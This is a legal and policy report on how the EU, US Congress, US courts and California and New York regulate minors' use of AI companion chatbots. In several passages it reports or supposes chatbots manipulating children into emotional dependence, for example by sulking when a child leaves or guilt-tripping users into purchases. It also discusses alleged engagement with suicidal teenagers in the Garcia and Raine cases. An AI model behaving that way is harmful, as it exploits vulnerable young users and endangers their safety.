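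Breaching Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, which for a large company can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban suits extreme cases, such as a chatbot that draws a child into dangerous dares, but it works poorly against a friendly character that slowly takes up more of a child's evenings. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the Act's drafters did not have relationships with AI in mind. China's 2026 Measures name emotional dependence and do not require significant harm, so they may be easier to apply to such a character, although their wording is vague.

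### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people are clearly told they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the first conversation. Providers can skip the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to the recitals, the provider of a system also meant for children should take their age into account, so a company with many 12-year-old users should not rely on what an adult would find obvious.

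One notice at the start satisfies the EU rule, whereas China requires a provider to repeat the message when a user shows signs of dependence. The Embassy of Good Science's *Policy brief “Ethical challenges of AI companions”*, by the research project AIOLIA, argues that such transparency is not enough for companions. That is surely right about dependence. The French girl probably knows that her friend is software. A notice protects her from being deceived about that, but she can still become attached.

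In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed some of its duties, but not the ban in Article 5 or the duty to disclose.

| Duty under the AI Act | Start date | Relevance to the girl's app |
|---|---|---|
| No exploiting of vulnerabilities due to age | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Applies to what the character produces |
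| No AI for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 | Matters if the app makes images |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Matters if the app reads emotions from a voice |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 | Could matter for a talking toy |

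The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that infer feelings from biometric data such as a voice or a face. An app that infers from a child's voice that she is sad is therefore probably high-risk, and from December 2027 its provider will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Inferring sadness from her typed messages does not make an app high-risk on this ground.

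### Consent and age under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to the girl's app because the company handles her personal data. Eurochild's *Joint Letter EP Digital Omnibus on AI February 2026* (2026) cites Recital 38, under which children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks. This protection applies in particular to the use of their data for marketing and building user profiles.

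Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which a child can consent to an online service's use of her data. The standard age is 16, but each member state can lower it to as little as 13. Germany and Ireland kept 16, while France chose 15, Italy 14 and Sweden 13. A 14-year-old can consent alone in Italy or Sweden. In France she and a parent must consent together, and in Germany a parent must consent or authorise her to do so. The company must make reasonable efforts, given the available technology, to check that the consent comes from a parent.

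Article 8 applies only when a company relies on consent, and the GDPR gives companies other legal grounds for using data, so the article does not set a minimum age for going online. The app's provider could argue that it has to process the girl's messages to carry out its contract with her, because a chatbot cannot answer a message without reading it. National contract law would then determine whether a 14-year-old can make such a contract. Article 8 is more likely to matter for optional uses of her data, such as personalised advertising.

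Regulators can use the GDPR to stop a company from processing data unlawfully, as Italy's regulator did with Replika and DeepSeek, although the GDPR has no list of banned features. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Training on minors' conversations

If the company wants to train its model on the girl's chats, it needs a legal ground for that as well. It has two realistic choices. One is consent, which brings in Article 8 and the French age of 15. The other is "legitimate interests", which requires no consent but has three conditions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied them to AI models in an opinion of December 2024:

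- The company must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as improving its chatbot.
- It must need the personal data for that purpose, and have no less intrusive way to achieve it.
- Its interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the people concerned.

The GDPR requires companies to take particular care over the last condition when the person is a child. The Board also considers what people reasonably expect. A girl who tells a virtual friend about a fight with her mother probably does not expect the company to use the story to train its next model. The company could strengthen its case by removing names, explaining the practice in simple language and offering an easy way to opt out, but a regulator could well decide that the child's interests still outweigh the company's.

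Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and certain other matters, whatever the person's age. A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to use such data and will usually need explicit consent. Companion chats contain a lot of this information, and the company cannot easily separate it from the rest when a child writes about depression and homework in the same sentence. The safest course is to leave minors' chats out of training, though the company must first know which users are minors.

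Chinese law also takes the child's age into account, so it classes a 12-year-old's taste in music as sensitive data, while the GDPR classes it as ordinary data. Both laws give extra protection to a 15-year-old's account of her depression.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for using personal data to develop AI. The change would give companies more legal certainty, but they would still have to weigh their interests against a child's.

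### Parliament's minimum age and the Commission's answer

On 26 November 2025 the European Parliament called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Children aged 13 to 15 could use them with a parent's consent. The resolution passed by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. It is not binding, because only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind.

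The statistics behind the resolution were mostly about phones and social media. Euronews' *How does the EU protect minors online?* (2026) cites Parliament's report, which found that 78% of 13- to 17-year-olds check their devices hourly and a quarter of young people admit to smartphone addiction. These figures may justify concern about TikTok, but they don't help much in choosing a minimum age for companion chatbots.

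The Commission responded on 17 September 2026 by proposing the EU KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy). It would set a single minimum age of 15 for opening one's own account on social networks and video platforms that pose certain risks, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that children of 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" that a parent sets up, with limited contacts and a one-hour daily limit. Younger children could not have accounts, though parents could let them watch child-friendly video services.

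The Commission's proposal differs from Parliament's position on AI companions. Article 14 would let children under 13 use chatbots and companions if a parent enabled and controlled their access. A 12-year-old could therefore use an AI companion but not open a TikTok account. Galissaire accepts that there may be good reasons for this difference but wants evidence for it.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that parental control is enough. 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, but the figure was only 26% according to parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children, and 42% had none. Parents cannot supervise a chatbot they do not know about. They would find out if it stayed locked until they approved it, but only if the child gave her real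 age.

A ban for under-16s would also have drawbacks. Teenagers in the survey mostly used AI to find information, learn and do schoolwork, and a ban on companions would need a definition that still allowed those uses. The Commission avoids that problem by letting minors use all chatbots and regulating how the chatbots behave.

### What the KIDS Act would change in a chatbot

Article 14 would impose the same duties on AI companions and "general conversational chatbots", so Roeingh observes that the distinction between them has little legal importance. EU regulators would therefore avoid the dispute China faces over whether Doubao counts as a companion. A chatbot would still have to meet one of the two definitions for these duties to apply, and Roeingh considers their boundaries hard to predict.

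The protections would apply to every user unless the provider had established through age assurance that the person was an adult. In outline, providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- stop using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones by default, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies would not have to do the monitoring;
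- keep chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games from starting automatically or appearing prominently, and make them easy to opt out of.

The rule on dependence would go further than the AI Act, because a regulator would not have to prove significant harm. But providers would have to predict which designs create dependence, and Roeingh doubts that they can. A character that sulks when a child leaves, or tells her that nobody else understands her, is a clear case, but one that is always patient and kind may have a similar effect. Roeingh adds that these habits can come from language model training, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

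Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, announced that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is milder and does not ban virtual friends, emotional conversation or virtual boyfriends, although a boyfriend character would be hard to design without encouraging dependence. China's ban on virtual partners is much easier to enforce because an inspector only has to identify the character's role.

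The limit on memory is easier to test, and would change the girl's app more. If she told the character on Monday that her best friend had dropped her, the character could not ask about it on Tuesday. That would remove much of the feeling that someone knows her. It could also make the app less useful, for example if a homework tutor forgot that she struggles with fractions. The rule is only a default, so she or a parent could apparently switch memory on.

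The safety exception addresses a real danger. If the girl mentioned suicide on Monday, a chatbot with no record of it could misread a vague message on Tuesday. But to use the exception, the provider has to keep some record of what she wrote and decide which parts matter for safety. It would therefore keep her most sensitive messages and could discard only the harmless ones.

Exempting small companies from monitoring is a weakness. Users' dependence on a companion app grows over weeks, so tests before launch will often miss it, and a company with few staff can have many users.

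The authorities that enforce the AI Act would also supervise chatbots under the KIDS Act. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal includes fines of up to 6%. Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal becomes law, and they can change its age limits, duties or treatment of AI companions.

### Spending and manipulation under the Digital Fairness Act

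The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an existing consumer law, bans direct appeals to children to buy something, so the character in the girl's app may not tell her, "Buy me this dress." It is less clear how far the directive covers a character that only looks sad in its old clothes.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing that directive with the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar ban, but only for online platforms, while the new one would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the provider of a private companion app (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

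The proposal would also require companies to show prices in real money beside any virtual currency. In products aimed at minors or known to be popular with them, virtual currency would be off for minors until a parent approved it. The girl could not buy clothes for her character with "hearts" or "gems" without a parent's approval. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the Commission also wants to let users switch off addictive features and to ban selling minors loot boxes, whose contents are unknown.

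Traders would not be allowed to use profiling to target advertising at anyone they knew "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. They would not have to collect more data to find out, which protects privacy but gives companies a reason not to learn their users' ages. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which would have protected lonely users of any age, but it left this ban out of the article on advertising.

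Some critics quoted by The Brussels Times accuse the Commission of giving in to technology companies. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find many valuable ideas in the proposal but also parts that need clarifying. They leave open how well it would protect consumers who deal with AI agents. The law would apply 12 months after entering into force, and neither Parliament nor the member states had taken a position when the Commission published the proposal.

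### The age verification app and its critics

The Commission published the first version of its own age verification app in July 2025, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, declared the app technically ready in April 2026. A user proves her age to the app once, for example with a passport or a national electronic identity. The app then receives a digital certificate that she is over a certain age. When a website requires proof of age, the app sends it without her name or birth date, and the organisation that issued the certificate should not learn which websites she visits.

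This reveals much less than sending each company a copy of a passport. Supporters can also argue that the present system fails children, since most of the 11- and 12-year-olds in the French survey who used AI companions were below the minimum age in the services' own terms. A common tool would give small companies a cheap way to check ages, and a single EU age limit would spare them from following a different rule in each country.

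The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who advises the EU institutions on privacy, considers the age checks planned in the KIDS Act unnecessary and immature, according to Meineck (2026) in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*. Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the proposal would put online services behind age gates and undermine every user's privacy. The technology industry association CCIA Europe also warns of an unavoidable loss of privacy in Peters (2026), *EU Online Age Checks Make Privacy Trade-Offs Unavoidable, CCIA Europe Warns*. Its members would have to carry out the checks, so they also have a commercial reason to object.

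*So breit ist die Kritik an Alterskontrollen im EU Kids Act* (Meineck, 2026) also lists organisations that work with children among the critics, including the German child protection association Kinderschutzbund and parents' groups, alongside the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. From a children's rights point of view, age limits can deny children information and contact they have a right to under the UN Convention. Parental controls can also make it harder for a girl to seek help if her parents would refuse to let her.

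For chatbots, the privacy objection applies most strongly to adults. The KIDS Act would let adults chat without proving their age, but they would get the version for minors, with memory off by default. Many adults would probably verify their age to get the full version, even though the rule was written for children. The Commission's app would limit what each company learns from these checks.

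## US federal law, lawsuits and bills

Congress has passed no law specifically on minors and chatbots. The main federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, covers only children under 13. Much of the pressure on chatbot companies to protect teenagers has come from lawsuits by bereaved parents. In 2026 Congress worked on several chatbot bills, while some members tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

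### Children under 13

COPPA covers online services directed to children under 13, and other services that knowingly collect personal information from them, as Baker Botts' *Big Changes for Small Users* (2025) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces COPPA, looks at a service's subject matter, characters and advertising to decide whether it is directed to children. COPPA clearly covers a talking bear app for six-year-olds, but it covers ChatGPT, which has a minimum age of 13, only where OpenAI has "actual knowledge" that a user is younger.

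This test is much narrower than the one in Britain's Children's Code, which applies to any service that children are likely to use. A company that asks for a birth date and gets a false one does not know that it is dealing with a child. Chatbots complicate this because children may reveal their age in conversation. If a girl writes that she is in fourth grade, the company has her message on its servers, though perhaps no employee has read it. It is unclear whether the company then "knows" her age, and that uncertainty gives it a reason not to build software that would detect such messages.

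A provider covered by COPPA must tell a parent what data it collects and get verifiable consent before collecting any, with limited exceptions. It can verify the parent with a signed form, a card payment, a video call or an identity document. Parents can later see the data, have the provider delete it and refuse further collection. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) is the first update to the detailed rules since 2013, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), the changes include a wider definition of personal information and stricter limits on keeping it. Companies also need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Data Protection Report's *FTC's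 COPPA Rule Changes Include AI Training Consent Requirement* (2025) quotes the FTC's view that disclosure for training AI is not integral.

A company that builds a maths tutor for eight-year-olds on another company's model may send a child's question to the model's owner to get an answer. It needs the parent's separate consent before letting the owner train on the question, and a parent who refuses can still let the child use the tutor.

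The separate consent is needed only when the provider shares data with someone else. A provider that trains its own model on an eight-year-old's chats can rely on the parent's general consent if it described this use beforehand. But it may not keep the chats indefinitely. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the FTC accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings for years, partly to improve its speech recognition. A year earlier, the FTC made the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, destroy any algorithms it had built from data collected without parental consent. A similar order would worry a chatbot company far more than a fine, because the company could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

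These protections end when a child turns 13. After that, COPPA doesn't stop a companion app from storing a teenager's conversations, inferring her moods and training on what she says about her parents' divorce, all without asking anyone's permission. The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that promises not to train on teenagers' chats has to keep its promise, but it doesn't have to make one. COPPA also doesn't limit what a chatbot may say to a child of any age, so it doesn't prohibit a chatbot from begging a nine-year-old not to leave once a parent has consented to the data collection.

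A 2024 bill known as COPPA 2.0 would have closed part of the gap by extending privacy protection to teenagers under 17. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 as part of a package, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, but the House of Representatives did not take it up.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Parents of teenagers have had to rely on much older law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had invested heavily in the company, Courthouse News reports. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices.

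Product liability was the most important of these. A manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took care in making it. Courts often consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury at an acceptable cost. For a chatbot, the alternative might include an age check, or software that ends a romantic role-play when the user mentions suicide. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

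Product liability is hard to apply to software because courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed these claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas or expressions in it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia pursue Google and the founders as well, according to Futurism.

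At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Her distinction between design and expression would also have been hard to apply at trial. A missing age check is plainly design. But if a character tells a boy that it loves him and wants him to come home, those words are expression, while the company's decision to build characters that profess love is arguably design.

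Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia, called the ruling historic. But Goldman (2025) wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits may go on to "extinguish the AI industry", though neither has happened so far.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle before trial with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five cases. Because they settled, the cases produced no verdict or appeal ruling on whether a companion app can be a defective product. Conway's order may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

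### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine brought a similar case over ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Their son Adam, a California high school student, died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after long conversations with it. That August, they sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They are suing both for their own loss and on Adam's behalf, as Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* shows.

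Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, it would support the product theory, because a safer design was already running in the same product. OpenAI could answer that blocking a song lyric is easier than deciding when to cut off a desperate teenager, who may be worse off if the chatbot stops replying.

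OpenAI's defence, filed in November 2025, focused on causation. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The number of referrals can support either side, because it also implies that ChatGPT repeatedly recognised the danger and continued the conversation.

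No court seems to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI is liable. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI from courts across California, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California (2026) lists *Raine* among them. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

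Lawsuits fill only part of the gap that COPPA leaves. They cover teenagers, any kind of chatbot and any kind of design, which no federal statute does. Both companies changed their products for minors after the suits began. But a family can usually sue only after a serious injury, so a minor who has only become lonelier has no realistic claim. The family must also prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

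### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect minors who use chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

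The FTC asked how the companies make money from the time people spend chatting, how they design and approve characters, what they test for before and after launch, how they enforce age limits and what they do with the content of conversations. The answers could show things outsiders cannot learn from the product, such as whether a company measured how attached its young users became and then rewarded staff for increasing that attachment.

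Such studies often take years, and no findings appear to have come out by early December 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports new demands in October, but these concern the risks of the most advanced models, not companionship.

### The GUARD Act

The strictest bill before Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18, even with a parent's consent. The ban would include chatbots that act as virtual friends, which China's ban does not cover.

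Everything depends on the definition of a companion. In the text that Hawley offered as a replacement for the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), a chatbot is an "AI companion" if it simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction and does at least one of the following:

- it persistently responds in ways that suggest affection or attachment to the user;
- it engages in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures;
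- it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

The second item could easily cover ChatGPT. If a 15-year-old writes that nobody at school likes her, she has made an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic answer arguably simulates an emotional interaction. Unlike China's rules, the bill doesn't require the interaction to be "continuing". It doesn't cover chatbots that can answer only on a narrow subject, such as a shop's returns policy. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot would have to check every user's age or train the chatbot to respond unemotionally whenever a user of unverified age brings up their feelings.

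Age checks would work as follows:

1. Every user of a companion needs an account.
2. On the day the law takes effect, 180 days after enactment, the provider freezes all existing accounts.
3. To unfreeze an account, or open a new one, the user has to prove that they are an adult. A typed birth date is not enough.
4. The provider repeats the check from time to time.

Acceptable proof includes a government identity document, or age information from a bank, phone or app store account if that information is based on such a document. Providers may also use any other commercially reasonable method that can determine with "reasonable certainty" whether a user is an adult. Estimating age from a face probably would not meet that standard for anyone near 18. Providers must collect as little data as possible and may not sell or share it. For age checks, they may not hire a company from a "covered nation",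 a category in US defence law that includes China and Russia.

Other duties would apply to all chatbots and users of all ages. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human. Whatever the topic, it would also have to warn users, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

The bill's penalties are far heavier than China's. The US Attorney General could seek up to $250,000 for each violation of the age check, disclosure or companion rules, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations. The bill would also create two crimes, with fines of up to $250,000 per offence. The first is making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second is making one available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring,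 that it solicits minors to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence, or pushes them into it. Both crimes cover other chatbots as well as companions. The bill would give families no new right to sue.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026 in front of parents whose children had died or harmed themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May, with no full Senate vote recorded, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us (*GUARD Act*).

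The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups consider the bill's language overly broad. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the bill would in effect keep minors off chatbots altogether, shut parents out of the decision and deprive children of AI tutors, coaches and therapists. The point about tutors is persuasive because the bill defines a companion so loosely. The point about therapists is weaker because it assumes that the products work and are safe for a 14-year-old, which is a large part of what the lawsuits dispute.

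### Bills built on disclosure and parental tools

Most rival bills would let minors keep using chatbots and change what the chatbot tells them or what their parents can control.

| Bill | Main proposals on minors and chatbots | Latest step found |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No companions under 18; age checks for companion users | On the Senate calendar, 11 May 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI; advice to take a break after three hours (March version) | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 |
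| SAFE KIDS Act | A federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in the Senate, 23 June 2026 |
| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no romantic interactions with children or encouragement of self-harm | Announced July 2026 |
| Senate Commerce Committee package | Privacy safeguards; "family accounts" through which parents manage access | Approved in committee, 5 August 2026 |

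The KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the EU proposal of the same name, has advanced furthest of the federal bills. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). It combines 14 earlier proposals, mostly about social media. According to Axios, the version that a committee approved in March would forbid chatbots to pose as doctors, therapists or other licensed professionals, which could matter to a teenager looking for help. Its reminder after three hours of use would come an hour later than China's and would reach very few children.

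The bill is stalled by a disagreement over social media. Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026) explains that the House left out a "duty of care", a general legal obligation on companies to prevent harm to minors, and that the bill's Senate critics declared it dead. Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee then unanimously approved its own package. Both sides want safeguards for chatbots, but the dispute over Instagram and YouTube is holding them up.

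Two smaller Senate bills cover only chatbots. John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wrote one in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes the other, by Andy Kim and Jon Husted. Their bill comes closest to China's ban on virtual partners because it targets romance but not other companionship.

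In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for the lighter approach, in which lawmakers require transparency, give parents useful controls and aim safeguards at harms that researchers have documented, instead of copying age checks and bans from social media. But parental controls only work if parents use them. Most Chinese parents do not regularly turn on minors' mode, and American parents may be no more likely to use similar controls.

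They also depend on parents who can be trusted with them. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) objects to another bill of this type in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Mullin argues that families differ in how much freedom they give a 16-year-old, and that a law making one arrangement compulsory takes that choice away from them. Unlike ITIF, which objects that the GUARD Act would give parents no say, Mullin objects to the government deciding how parents exercise their say.

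### The First Amendment

China's regulators can ban a type of chatbot character without considering the company's right to free speech. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts laws that limit speech. Courts also apply it to lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power to punish it.

Character Technologies relied on this argument in *Garcia*. Its lawyers cited cases lost by families who had blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes "a mountain of case-law precedent" behind the argument. The company also invoked its users' right to receive speech, which does not require the chatbot to have rights.

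Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Conway rejected the defence for the time being and refused to dismiss the claims. She was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, though she accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. That criticism has some force, because people choose how a character behaves, and a reader can learn from a text or be moved by it whoever or whatever produced it. However, a song is speech because a person wrote it to express something, and nobody at Character Technologies wrote the messages to Sewell. A higher court could well disagree with Conway, but the settlement means that it will not do so in this case.

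If chatbot output is speech, whether a child safety law survives in court depends largely on what it restricts. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. The majority reasoned that states may keep sexual material from minors, and that the burden an age check places on adults is incidental to that aim. It therefore applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

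That reasoning supports a law requiring age checks for sexually explicit chatbots. It gives much less support to the GUARD Act's wider ban, which also covers non-sexual chatbots, because minors have a right to most speech that isn't sexual. A court could instead apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the narrowest effective means. The bill seems to have been drafted with that test in mind, since its findings declare the protection of children from AI companions "a compelling governmental interest".

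The test is hard to meet. In 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed only a correlation between games and aggression. The research on chatbots and loneliness has the same weakness. Opponents would also point to parental controls as a less restrictive alternative. Supporters would have better evidence on suicide, because they could show judges the conversations. They might also argue that a ban on simulated relationships regulates a product's conduct rather than its words.

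### Federal attempts to override state laws

States are legislating on chatbot safety while Congress is still debating it. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills, and California and New York already have statutes in force. Congress can override, or "preempt", state law on a subject, and AI companies would much prefer one federal rule. As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted the states' chatbot laws.

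In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but leave their child safety protections in place. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but this one also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The provision creating the task force does not repeat the exception for child safety.

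In 2026, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same month, the White House offered to accept online safety laws for children, including federal age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

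The child safety bills, by contrast, would preserve stricter state laws. The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does. The KIDS Act would set minimum standards that states could exceed, and it omits the override of state AI laws that the industry wanted, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

An exception for "child safety" would still need careful drafting. It would clearly cover a state ban on sexual chatbots for minors, but it might not cover a law that requires every companion chatbot to respond properly to suicidal users of any age. A 15-year-old who has told the app she is 19 depends on that kind of law.

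## California's and New York's chatbot laws

New York and California passed their first chatbot laws in 2025. These mainly required companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human and to respond when a user talks about suicide. In 2026 both states passed much stricter laws that limit how a chatbot may talk to a minor and what it may remember. California's law also limits how long a minor can use a chatbot.

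### The first laws

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025), companies must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service and interrupt long sessions with a notice. The notice appears at least every three hours and reminds users that they are not talking to a human. These rules apply to users of any age, including minors who pose as adults. The attorney general enforces the law, and any fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to the New York State Senate.

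California's first law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), companies must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it has three further duties, set out in the California Legislature's text:

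- tell the minor that they are talking to an AI;
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

These duties are modest. Few minors chat long enough to see a three-hour reminder, and the rule on sexual content allows written sexual role-play as long as the chatbot produces no images and does not tell the minor to do anything.

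California's remedies are stronger than New York's because people injured by a violation can sue. They can recover the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, according to a California Legislature analysis. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Earlier versions of SB 243 were stricter. In July 2025 the bill still banned reward systems that foster addictive use and required regular independent audits, according to another California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly committee described a version that required reminders for all users, not only minors, and reports that counted suicidal thoughts prompted by the chatbot. The signed law requires companies to count referrals, so a case in which a chatbot raised suicide and failed to refer the user would not be counted.

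Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. He called the interactions it addressed "abhorrent" but feared the bill would effectively ban minors from using the technology. In his veto message, quoted by the California Legislature, he promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

### Which chatbots Adam's Law covers

The new bill, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

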